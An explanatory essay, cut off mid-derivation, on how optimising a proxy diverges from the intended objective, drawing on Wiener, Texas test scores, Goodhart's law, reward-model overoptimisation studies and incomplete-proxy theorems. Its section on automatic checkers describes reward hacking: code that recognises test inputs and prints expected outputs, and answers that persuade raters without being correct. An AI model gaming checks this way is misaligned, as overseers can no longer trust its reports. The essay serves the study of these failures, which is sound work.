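# When corrective feedback keeps a proxy-optimised system aligned with its intended objective

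## Proxies, optimisers and corrective feedback

An optimiser is any process that searches among options for ones with a higher score, such as a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network, a factory that plans its output, or a school system whose teachers try whatever raises marks. The intended objective is what its designers want it to achieve. Often they cannot measure this fully or in time, so they set the process to raise a measurable substitute, called a proxy. At first the two usually rise together, but with enough optimisation the proxy can keep rising while the intended objective falls, a stage known as overoptimisation. Corrective feedback is information about the intended objective that somebody uses to stop the system, revise the proxy or change the system's behaviour. Whether it works depends a good deal on whether it arrives in time, a concern older than modern machine learning.

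### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may sooner or later understand any machine they build. But he worried that they might understand it only after it had finished its task, so that their criticism would stay "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver has seen it and reacted.

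For Wiener, being able to intervene was not enough either, because human action is feedback action and needs information as well as strength. His example from neurology was a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. The owner of an automated bottle factory can likewise program it for maximum productivity, have every power to halt it, and still go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

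Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". People can then be safe either by giving the machine the correct purpose or by keeping a working means of interference, and corrective feedback is the second. Wiener already saw the need for it in 1949, when he wrote in a draft for *The New York Times*, quoted by Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past technology scares, that machines would do what people ask of them, which may differ from what people ought to ask.

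Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, its output contains only what people put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel (1981) was no less critical, calling Wiener's later view of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" that he thought blamed the computer for human failings.

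The argument about will does not answer the bottle factory example, though, because the machine there needs no desires of its own. The owner asks for productivity and gets it. The trouble arises in what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, because an instruction can have consequences that the person who gave it did not expect. Samuel is more persuasive about responsibility. If the fault lies in what people put in, then people have to find it and change it, which returns to Wiener's question of whether they can do so soon enough.

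### Test scores and learning

For example, a state wants children to learn to read and do mathematics but cannot observe learning directly, so it sets a test and attaches consequences to the results. Texas did this in the 1990s with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' appraisals and, in some cases, their pay. Here learning is the intended objective, the TAAS score is the proxy, and the optimiser is the school system, made up of many thousands of people who keep doing what raises scores.

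In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared score gains on TAAS with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test taken by a sample of pupils, with no rewards or penalties attached. They expressed gains as effect sizes (the change in average score divided by the standard deviation). Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on NAEP by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, while gains on TAAS ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP over a slightly earlier period, and by much more on TAAS.

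Klein and colleagues did not trace the cause, but the conditions allowed for score inflation. The state released the questions after each round and wrote very similar ones for the next year. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils and reported spending especially large amounts of class time on preparation. The comparison calls for caution because the two tests may not cover the same skills and pupils may try less hard when nothing is at stake, although a constant lack of effort would not distort the *gains*. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein and colleagues worked, found that Texas tended to outscore other states on NAEP after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* discusses the apparent conflict. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different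 testing systems, so the pattern is not limited to Texas.

The comparison shows that the proxy, TAAS, overstates progress. This is not strictly overoptimisation, because NAEP scores in Texas also rose. Optimising the proxy causes a gap, meaning a shortfall on the intended objective, if drilling takes time from teaching that would have helped pupils more. Overoptimisation would begin if further drilling left pupils knowing less than before while their TAAS scores kept rising. These situations could not be distinguished using TAAS results alone.

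### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

The general pattern is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart's law holds that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns correlations that are real, not spurious, but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examinations (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*). Institutions that manage by targets have run into the effect for decades.

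Goodhart's law describes an outcome without specifying its mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which differ in how much new feedback can correct them. Below, G is the intended objective and M is the proxy.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional failure, so any inexact measure is subject to it. If M = G + noise, choosing the highest M favours both high G and high noise. Suppose that pupils' knowledge is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that luck on the day of the test adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 5. Knowledge then accounts for 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8 of the variance in scores, so a pupil who scores 20 points above average is, in expectation, only 16 points above average in knowledge. Fresh feedback cannot eliminate this effect, but a second, independent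 test of the same pupils shows how large it is.

In extremal failure, optimisation carries the system into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Wiener's article gives an example that predates the category. The checkers machines of his day weighed pieces and positions the same way throughout a game, which worked well until the board was nearly empty and the main problem became manoeuvre. He suggested a second round of learning for the end game. Of the four failures, this is the one that new feedback can best repair, because designers can use observations from the region the optimiser has reached to refit the proxy there.

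Causal failure occurs when somebody raises M by some means other than raising G. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills may weaken the relation between one test and another, and one who alters the marks destroys the relation between marks and learning. Feedback helps here only if it includes a separate measurement of G, because more data on M would merely confirm that M is high.

Adversarial failure requires other agents, with their own aims, who respond to the choice of M. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly apocryphal) example of colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, a school under pressure could hold weak pupils back a year. Klein and colleagues point out that this would probably raise the average score in each grade but lower it at each age. Revising the measure fixes the problem only until the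 agents adapt to the new measure or start manipulating the feedback itself.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes the fourfold division, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that regressional failure hardly resembles what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some force when it comes to correction, because if noise is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, and there is less to correct than in the other cases.

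### How developers train language models against a proxy

Developers of language models rely on two main kinds of proxy. One is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Until someone collects new comparisons, this training receives no further human judgement, and the reward model scores a great many answers that no person reads.

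Automatic checkers take the reward model's place where a program can test the answer. The checker compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This removes the errors of a fitted reward model, but passing the checks is still only a proxy for being correct. Code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs gets full marks without solving anything. Catching it takes an audit, a check that reveals whether an output the evaluator accepted is really correct; here a programmer might read the code, or run it on inputs that the tests left out. ("Evaluator" covers whatever does the scoring in training, be it a reward model, a checking program or a person.)

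### The feedback loop

Corrective feedback happens in steps. The system acts on its proxy, and a gap opens and grows between the proxy and the intended objective. Somebody observes the gap, and somebody, possibly in a different office, decides what to do about it. The correction takes effect some time later, and the system has usually kept acting in the meantime.

If the bottle factory makes 1,000 bottles a day more than anyone will buy, an owner who finds out after six months has about 180,000 surplus bottles. An owner who counts the stock every month, and can halt the line the same day, never has more than about 30,000. This surplus grows at a steady rate, but some gaps between proxy and objective grow faster as they get larger, as can happen when a recommendation system is trained on clicks that its own earlier recommendations produced. A gap that doubles every month is twice its original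 size after one month and 64 times after six, so delay is far more harmful than when the gap grows steadily.

Correction can take three forms. Stopping the system requires the least knowledge, because the owner has to know that something is wrong but not what the factory should have been maximising. However, it repairs nothing, and it comes too late if the damage is irreversible. Revising the proxy requires more knowledge, because somebody has to work out what the old measure missed. Wiener's learning machines did a version of this when they paused from time to time and reweighted their evaluation of the board to fit their record of wins and losses. Their intended objective was to win, and the result was plain at the end of every game. Few designers have that advantage. The third option is to leave the proxy in place and penalise a particular behaviour, as when a state punishes schools for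 altering answer sheets or a developer subtracts reward whenever a monitor detects code written to fool the tests. This works on behaviour that somebody has identified and can detect. The incentive that produced the behaviour remains, and it can push the system towards a variant that the penalty does not cover.

Whether any of these keeps the gap small depends on six quantities. The first four are numbers, and a mathematical model may have a correction threshold in one or more of them, meaning a value at which the gap changes from bounded to growing.

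- Speed of divergence is how fast the gap, written x, grows when nobody corrects it. Where the gap feeds itself, the self-reinforcing growth rate is written a.
- The revision interval, δ, is the time between two corrections, or the amount of optimisation between them. In training the amount is often the more telling unit: a faster computer fits more optimisation into the same week, and revisions have to outpace the optimisation.
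- Correction strength, k, is the fraction of the gap that feedback removes per unit of time.
- Delay, τ, runs from the moment a gap arises to the moment the correction takes effect. It differs from the interval. A ministry that revises its tests every year, using results that are two years old, has an interval of one year and a delay of at least two, and meeting more often would not make the results any fresher.
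- Information is what the feedback reveals about the intended objective. A bare signal that something has gone wrong is enough for stopping, but it does not tell anyone how to rewrite the proxy.
- Independence is the degree to which the feedback lies beyond the influence of the system under correction. NAEP had a good deal of it in Texas, because no teacher's pay depended on the result. A human rater has less when the model under training can learn to write answers that persuade the rater without being right.

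## How the proxy and the goal come apart when nothing is corrected

The behaviour of an uncorrected system determines how fast and how strong a correction has to be. The main unknowns are how far optimisation can go before performance on the intended objective starts to fall, how steeply it falls, and whether anyone watching only the proxy would notice. Much of the careful measurement comes from experiments on language models, because researchers can repeat the same optimisation against proxies of different quality.

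### Measuring the fall with a stand-in for human judgement

Tracing the whole course of overoptimisation takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. They could check the gold score as often as they liked.

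They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model as it is, draws n answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. As a measure of the amount of optimisation they took the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the system's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. If the initial system gives answer y with probability p(y) and the optimised system gives it with probability q(y), the divergence is

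D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

averaged over prompts. It is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling D = log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 candidates correspond to about 6 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

Gao and colleagues worked with d = √D. Measured from its starting level, the gold reward R followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

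Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit shrinks. Each method has its own α and β. Both change with the size of the proxy reward model under best-of-n sampling, but under reinforcement learning β changes while α stays nearly constant. The best-of-n formula is better supported, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near that point.

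For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the gold reward is α − 2βd. Setting this to zero shows that the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Reaching d = 2 takes about 147 samples per prompt, while reaching d = 4 takes about 24 million, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

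For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the system has lost everything it gained at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, those distances are 2.7 and 7.4. The peak is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it outwards by 65%, compared with 25% under the best-of-n formula.

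Dividing the gain and the distance in each formula by their values at the peak removes α and β. If u is the rescaled distance, the gain as a share of its peak is 2u − u² for best-of-n sampling and u(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning.

| Distance relative to the peak (u) | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 94% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
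| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

In reinforcement learning without a penalty on divergence, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the left-hand column can be read as training time. A slight overshoot loses little of the gain, which also makes it hard to detect. A best-of-n system 25% past its peak has lost only 6% of its gain. Suppose the peak gain equals one standard deviation of the gold score, as in the worked example (Gao and colleagues scaled gold scores to a standard deviation of 1). Detecting the loss at two standard errors would then take about 2,000 accurately graded answers at the peak and another 2,000 at the overshoot. The proxy score doesn't show the loss, because it keeps rising roughly linearly in d.

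Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues tried language models of only two sizes. The larger gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, so the decline did not start earlier in the more capable model. Penalising divergence from the initial model had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

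Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because with only that noise the gold reward would rise whenever the proxy did. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their experiment leaves out the possibility that human raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. It also leaves out deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because the models were too weak to do this.

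### What later measurements added

The fall also happens without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that adjust the language model directly to people's comparisons (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward, they found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

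Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of human feedback affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as √min(log C, D), where C is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and D is the divergence the designers allow. They argue that a system that has diverged by D nats can gain at most σ√(2D), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers. They also argue that C comparisons involve at most 2C answers, so even perfect use of the comparisons can only pick out the best of those answers. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of that best answer grows only as √log C.

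Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, Aouad and colleagues varied C from 600 to 300,000, and √log C accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For their smallest proxies, log C fitted almost as well. The theory covers how much a system can gain, but not how far it will fall afterwards. With the ideal proxy used in their proof, the gold reward levels off and never declines.

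### Why the rarest errors matter most

Whether the intended objective levels off or falls depends on the errors among the highest-scoring options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the intended objective and ξ is an error. They model optimisation as keeping only the options whose M exceeds a threshold m, which rises as optimisation gets stronger. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of a large error shrinks as its size grows. A normal distribution has a light tail, while a power law has a heavy one, in which doubling the size of an error only divides its probability by a fixed factor.

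Suppose that G follows a standard normal distribution and that the error, which is independent of G, exceeds z with probability 1/z³ for any z of at least 1. The chance that G exceeds 10 is less than 1 in 10²³, while the chance that the error does is 1 in 1,000, so almost every option that scores above 10 does so because of a large error. The average of G is about 1.1 among options that score above 4, about 0.3 among those above 10, and about 0.03 among those above 100. Stricter selection therefore raises the average of G at first and then brings it back towards 0, the average across all options, even though the score M keeps rising. If the error were normal, the average of G would keep rising as a fixed fraction of M.

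El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation becomes useless and strong when it does harm. If the goal G is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, G stops improving beyond some threshold but does not fall. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than G, the proxy M and G become negatively correlated among the top options. As a rough guide for heavy tails, they suggest that keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between M and G. This fraction is about half at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99.

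Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa had reached a similar conclusion in a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). They showed that if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and independent of a light-tailed goal, extreme selection on the proxy leaves the expected value of the goal no better than average. If the error has light enough tails instead, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

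However, the error is unlikely to be independent of G. A reward model's errors depend on the answer it is scoring, and a fluent falsehood scores too high because it is false. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which dependence makes the outcome far worse. The error averages zero at every level of G but has its thickest tail where G is lowest, so strong enough optimisation drives the expected value of G towards minus infinity.

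Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average of G among options above m approaches

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov(G, ξ)).

The ratio is the covariance of G with M divided by the variance of M. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and start out positively correlated, the proxy therefore remains worth optimising, whatever the dependence. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal still grows even as the correlation among the top options falls to zero.

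That reassurance does not apply to their heavy-tailed example, where the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. The expected goal then shrinks like 1/m^(b−1) (with the smallest possible error set to 1), where b is the exponent of the error's power law. For b = 3, it is about 0.01 at m = 10. A larger b means a lighter tail but makes the goal fall faster in this example, so tail thickness alone is not enough to predict how the goal will behave when error and goal are connected. This is a single constructed example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Without such studies, the tail results explain how the goal can fall but do not predict whether it will fall with a particular reward model.

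### One turning point or several

An imperfect proxy can be harmless. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n sampling still picks the best of the n answers. If a proxy does misrank answers and designers see the intended objective begin to fall, they need to know whether the objective might recover if they kept optimising.

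Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that the true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n sampling and similar methods. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. To see why, rank the initial system's answers by proxy score and let u be the share of answers that a given answer beats. The top one of n random answers has rank u with density n·u^(n−1). If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u, the expected true reward changes with n at the rate

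∫ r′(u)(−log u)uⁿ du,

taken from 0 to 1. Now suppose that r rises up to some rank and falls beyond it. The lower ranks contribute positively to the integral and the higher ranks negatively. Increasing n multiplies every contribution by further powers of u, which shrinks those from low ranks more. Once the negative part outweighs the positive part, it does so for every larger n, and the true reward never recovers.

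The argument requires r to have a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded true reward, but this is too broad because their proof counts the sign changes of a function that changes with n. A counterexample is r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰, for which the expected reward rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to about 0.18 near n = 170, then rises again towards 0.2. Such a proxy is wrong about good answers but partly right about the very best ones. Stopping when the expected reward first starts to fall would still be best here, but not if the last term were large enough.

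When the true reward has a single peak as n increases, designers can feasibly find the point at which to stop. Khalaf and colleagues solve for the n at which the true reward's rate of change is zero, using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Designers can also make the selection less aggressive by choosing randomly among the n candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned version of this random selection produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling once n reached about 50. Both methods require someone to have measured the true reward for the calibration sample.

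### Stopping early from a bound on the angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule for designers who cannot measure the true reward during training but can say roughly how wrong the proxy might be. They study small environments with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies form a vector η, called the occupancy measure. The reward function is also a vector, R, and the expected total reward is the dot product η·R.

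The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and optimising the proxy means moving through it in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving through the interior improves both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, and the same can happen at each later face.

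Let θ be the largest angle that the designers think possible between the two rewards, considering only the directions in which policies can vary. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is certain not to reduce the true reward only if φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. Since the proxy gained per unit of distance in η is proportional to cos φ, the designers can check this without knowing the true reward. They stop before the first step for which

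(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector).

With θ = 30°, optimisation continues as long as each step raises the proxy at least half as fast as the steepest conceivable direction would. With θ = 60°, each step must raise it at least 87% as fast, so optimisation stops earlier when the proxy is less trustworthy.

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 test cases. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% in randomly generated environments to 44% in a grid where the agent had to avoid a cliff. The rule loses this much because it stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle θ might fall, when the actual one would often have kept rising. That loss may be acceptable if a fall would be disastrous, but if a moderate fall is tolerable, it is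 a lot to give up to prevent a problem that arose in a fifth of cases.

The rule also depends on θ being at least as large as the true angle. If θ is smaller, the result can in the worst case be as bad as with no rule. The angle is all the designers need to know about the true reward, but they also need the occupancy measures, and estimating these in large environments takes substantial resources and gives noisy results.

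### When stopping is enough

Stopping the optimiser preserves the gains made so far but cannot add to them. Stopping is enough if the gain at the peak meets the designers' needs and they can find the peak, either by grading samples or from a bound they trust. Best-of-n sampling on a fixed task nearly meets these conditions. The designers calibrate n once and can lower it if they set it too high, so the only harm from an overshoot is the bad answers given in the meantime.

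If the peak is too low, no stopping point is good enough. The best-of-n system with α = 1 and β = 0.25 can gain at most 1. A better proxy that halved β would allow a gain of 2 at d = 4, where the old proxy's gain had fallen to zero. Building such a proxy requires new information about the intended objective. The bound of Aouad and colleagues implies that collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to obtain it. However, the bound assumes that people choose the comparisons without regard to the rewards, so it does not cover feedback on the answers the optimised system now produces, as when developers retrain the reward model during training. New information is also necessary where the proxy omits part of the intended objective, as in resource models of incomplete proxies, because stopping does not supply the missing part.

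A limit on divergence alone is unreliable when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that, when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy always has an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small divergence and a low true reward. Such a policy can work by making rare answers with enormous scores slightly more likely. Wahi also notes that a small change in behaviour can concentrate on an exploit that was already close to the starting point. In these cases the divergence doesn't reveal the problem, so somebody has to inspect the high-scoring answers.

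Designers can combine the two approaches by collecting more feedback when the stopping condition is met, an idea Karwowski and colleagues suggest but explore only briefly. With a maximum possible angle of θ = 30°, optimisation stops when the proxy's rate of gain drops below 50% of its maximum. If new judgements reduce θ to 10°, optimisation can continue until the rate drops below 17%.

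## How often the proxy must be revised

When a proxy leaves out something its designers care about, they have to decide how long to run it before replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a condition for systems that divide limited resources among several valuable things when the proxy covers only some of them. Under this condition, the time between revisions depends on how fast the system changes the world.

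### A proxy that leaves things out

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designers value. Their utility U(s) represents the intended objective and rises with every attribute. The constraint function C(s) also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so resources eventually run out and a gain in one attribute requires a reduction in another. Each attribute has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of them. The system changes the state gradually and in the long run pushes the proxy as high as the constraint permits.

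Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system that ranks posts or videos. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from ad revenue and engagement quality.

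If such a system settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound (Theorem 1 in the paper). If one were still above its bound, the system could lower it a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher. The result might still be good overall, because the extra ad revenue might be worth more than the lost diversity. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm grows without limit.

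The proof takes any utility level u, however low, and considers the set of all possible states with utility of at least u. If this set is compact (bounded and including its own edges), some state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, provided that the lower bound leaves room, the system can still lower an attribute the proxy omits and raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A system that keeps raising the proxy will therefore eventually push utility below u. Since u can be any level, a low enough lower bound makes the harm arbitrarily large, for any incomplete proxy and any route the system takes.

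Compactness means that moving the world in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, gives an example with two attributes. Utility is happiness x plus beauty y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty cannot fall below 0, happiness reaches about 4.25, and so does utility. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness reaches about 4.32 and utility falls to −5.7. The optimiser has given up 10 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, and a lower floor would reduce utility further.

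Neth also gives a case where compactness fails. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and utility is x + 2y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, giving up a unit of happiness always allows one more unit of beauty, which is worth twice as much. A system can then optimise a proxy that counts only beauty forever without harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to rule such cases out. Compactness holds if the value of an attribute relative to the resources it uses falls towards zero as the attribute grows, if raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and if the attributes contribute independently of one another to utility and to resource use.

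### The recommender day by day

Theorem 2 does not include a timescale. To add one to the recommender example, suppose that ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, written (1, 1, 7, 7). The squares of these values add up to 100, so the recommender has no spare resources. Suppose also that both proxy attributes grow by v a day while diversity and well-being shrink equally to make room. When the proxy attributes are each p, diversity and well-being are each √(50 − p²). With v = 0.1, the attributes change as follows:

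| Day | Ad revenue, engagement quality (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 20 | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 60 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 60.7 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility peaks after 4/v days, so the proxy should be revised by then. After 6/v days the whole gain is gone. Doubling v halves both times. Utility falls slowly at first. With v = 0.1, the recommender loses 13% of its gain in the first ten days after the peak and the other 87% in the next ten. The proxy keeps rising at a constant rate until the last day.

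The sum of squares rises with an attribute only while that attribute is at least 0, so the example fits the model only if no attribute can go negative. With the lower bounds at 0, utility cannot fall below 14.1 under this proxy, so the harm is bounded, though 14.1 is bad compared with 16.

### What compactness misses

Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that anything gets worse. In the happiness and beauty example, the utility of a world that starts at (2, 2) rises from 4 to 4.25 if beauty cannot fall below 0. For a recommender that started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with resources to spare, utility would rise from 12 to 14.1. The theorem shows only that the harm would be severe if the floor were low enough.

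The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some level m, the set of states with utility at least m contains every possible state. Leaving aside the lower bounds on attributes, this set extends without limit towards less of every attribute, so it is not compact. Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states as before and the proxy fails in the same way, but compactness no longer holds.

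The objection is right about what Theorem 2 can explain, since the theorem concerns unlimited harm and could hardly apply where harm has a limit. But the objection does not affect the timing. The times at which utility peaks and returns to its starting level depend only on how states rank, so they would remain 4/v and 6/v days under any rescaling of utility that preserves the ranking.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one attribute that is missing from the proxy and above its lower bound. The system then cannot end at a best state, because it drives all the missing attributes to their lower bounds. Actual Balance holds if some missing attribute is above its lower bound today and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than today's. A fixed proxy then eventually leaves the designers worse off than when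 they started.

Actual Balance is stronger than necessary, however. In the recommender, a state with no diversity can still have a utility of 17.3 if the other three attributes are equal, and so can a state with no well-being. Both exceed the starting utility of 16, so the recommender does not satisfy Actual Balance, even though optimising the proxy ends in harm. The harm comes from losing diversity and well-being together. A sufficient condition is that the current state is better than any state in which *all* the missing attributes are at their bounds. The recommender meets this condition, since the highest utility with both attributes at their bounds is 14.1.

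Neth acknowledges that all these conditions concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm arrives. Working that out requires an assumption about how the system moves.

### Revising the proxy at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the designers intervene every δ units of time. At each intervention, the designers look at the whole history of the state, then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume here that utility is concave and the constraint convex, so returns diminish smoothly.

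Revising the proxy does not by itself guarantee a gain. In the worst case, the system raises ad revenue at a tiny rate ε while diversity falls at rate 1/ε. The system is still optimising the proxy, because revenue is rising, but most of what it takes from diversity is wasted. However short the interval between revisions, a small enough ε makes it end in a loss. The best gain the designers can guarantee is therefore zero, which they get by switching the system off at once (Proposition 3).

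Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it does not destroy resources. It moves to a state only if no alternative would achieve at least the same proxy score while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. An efficient recommender can still cut diversity, but only as far as it must to increase ad revenue or engagement quality. This sets a minimum gain in the attributes the proxy includes for each unit lost in the others.

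The designers can then choose a proxy that makes the exchange worthwhile. They need the sensitivity of each attribute,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

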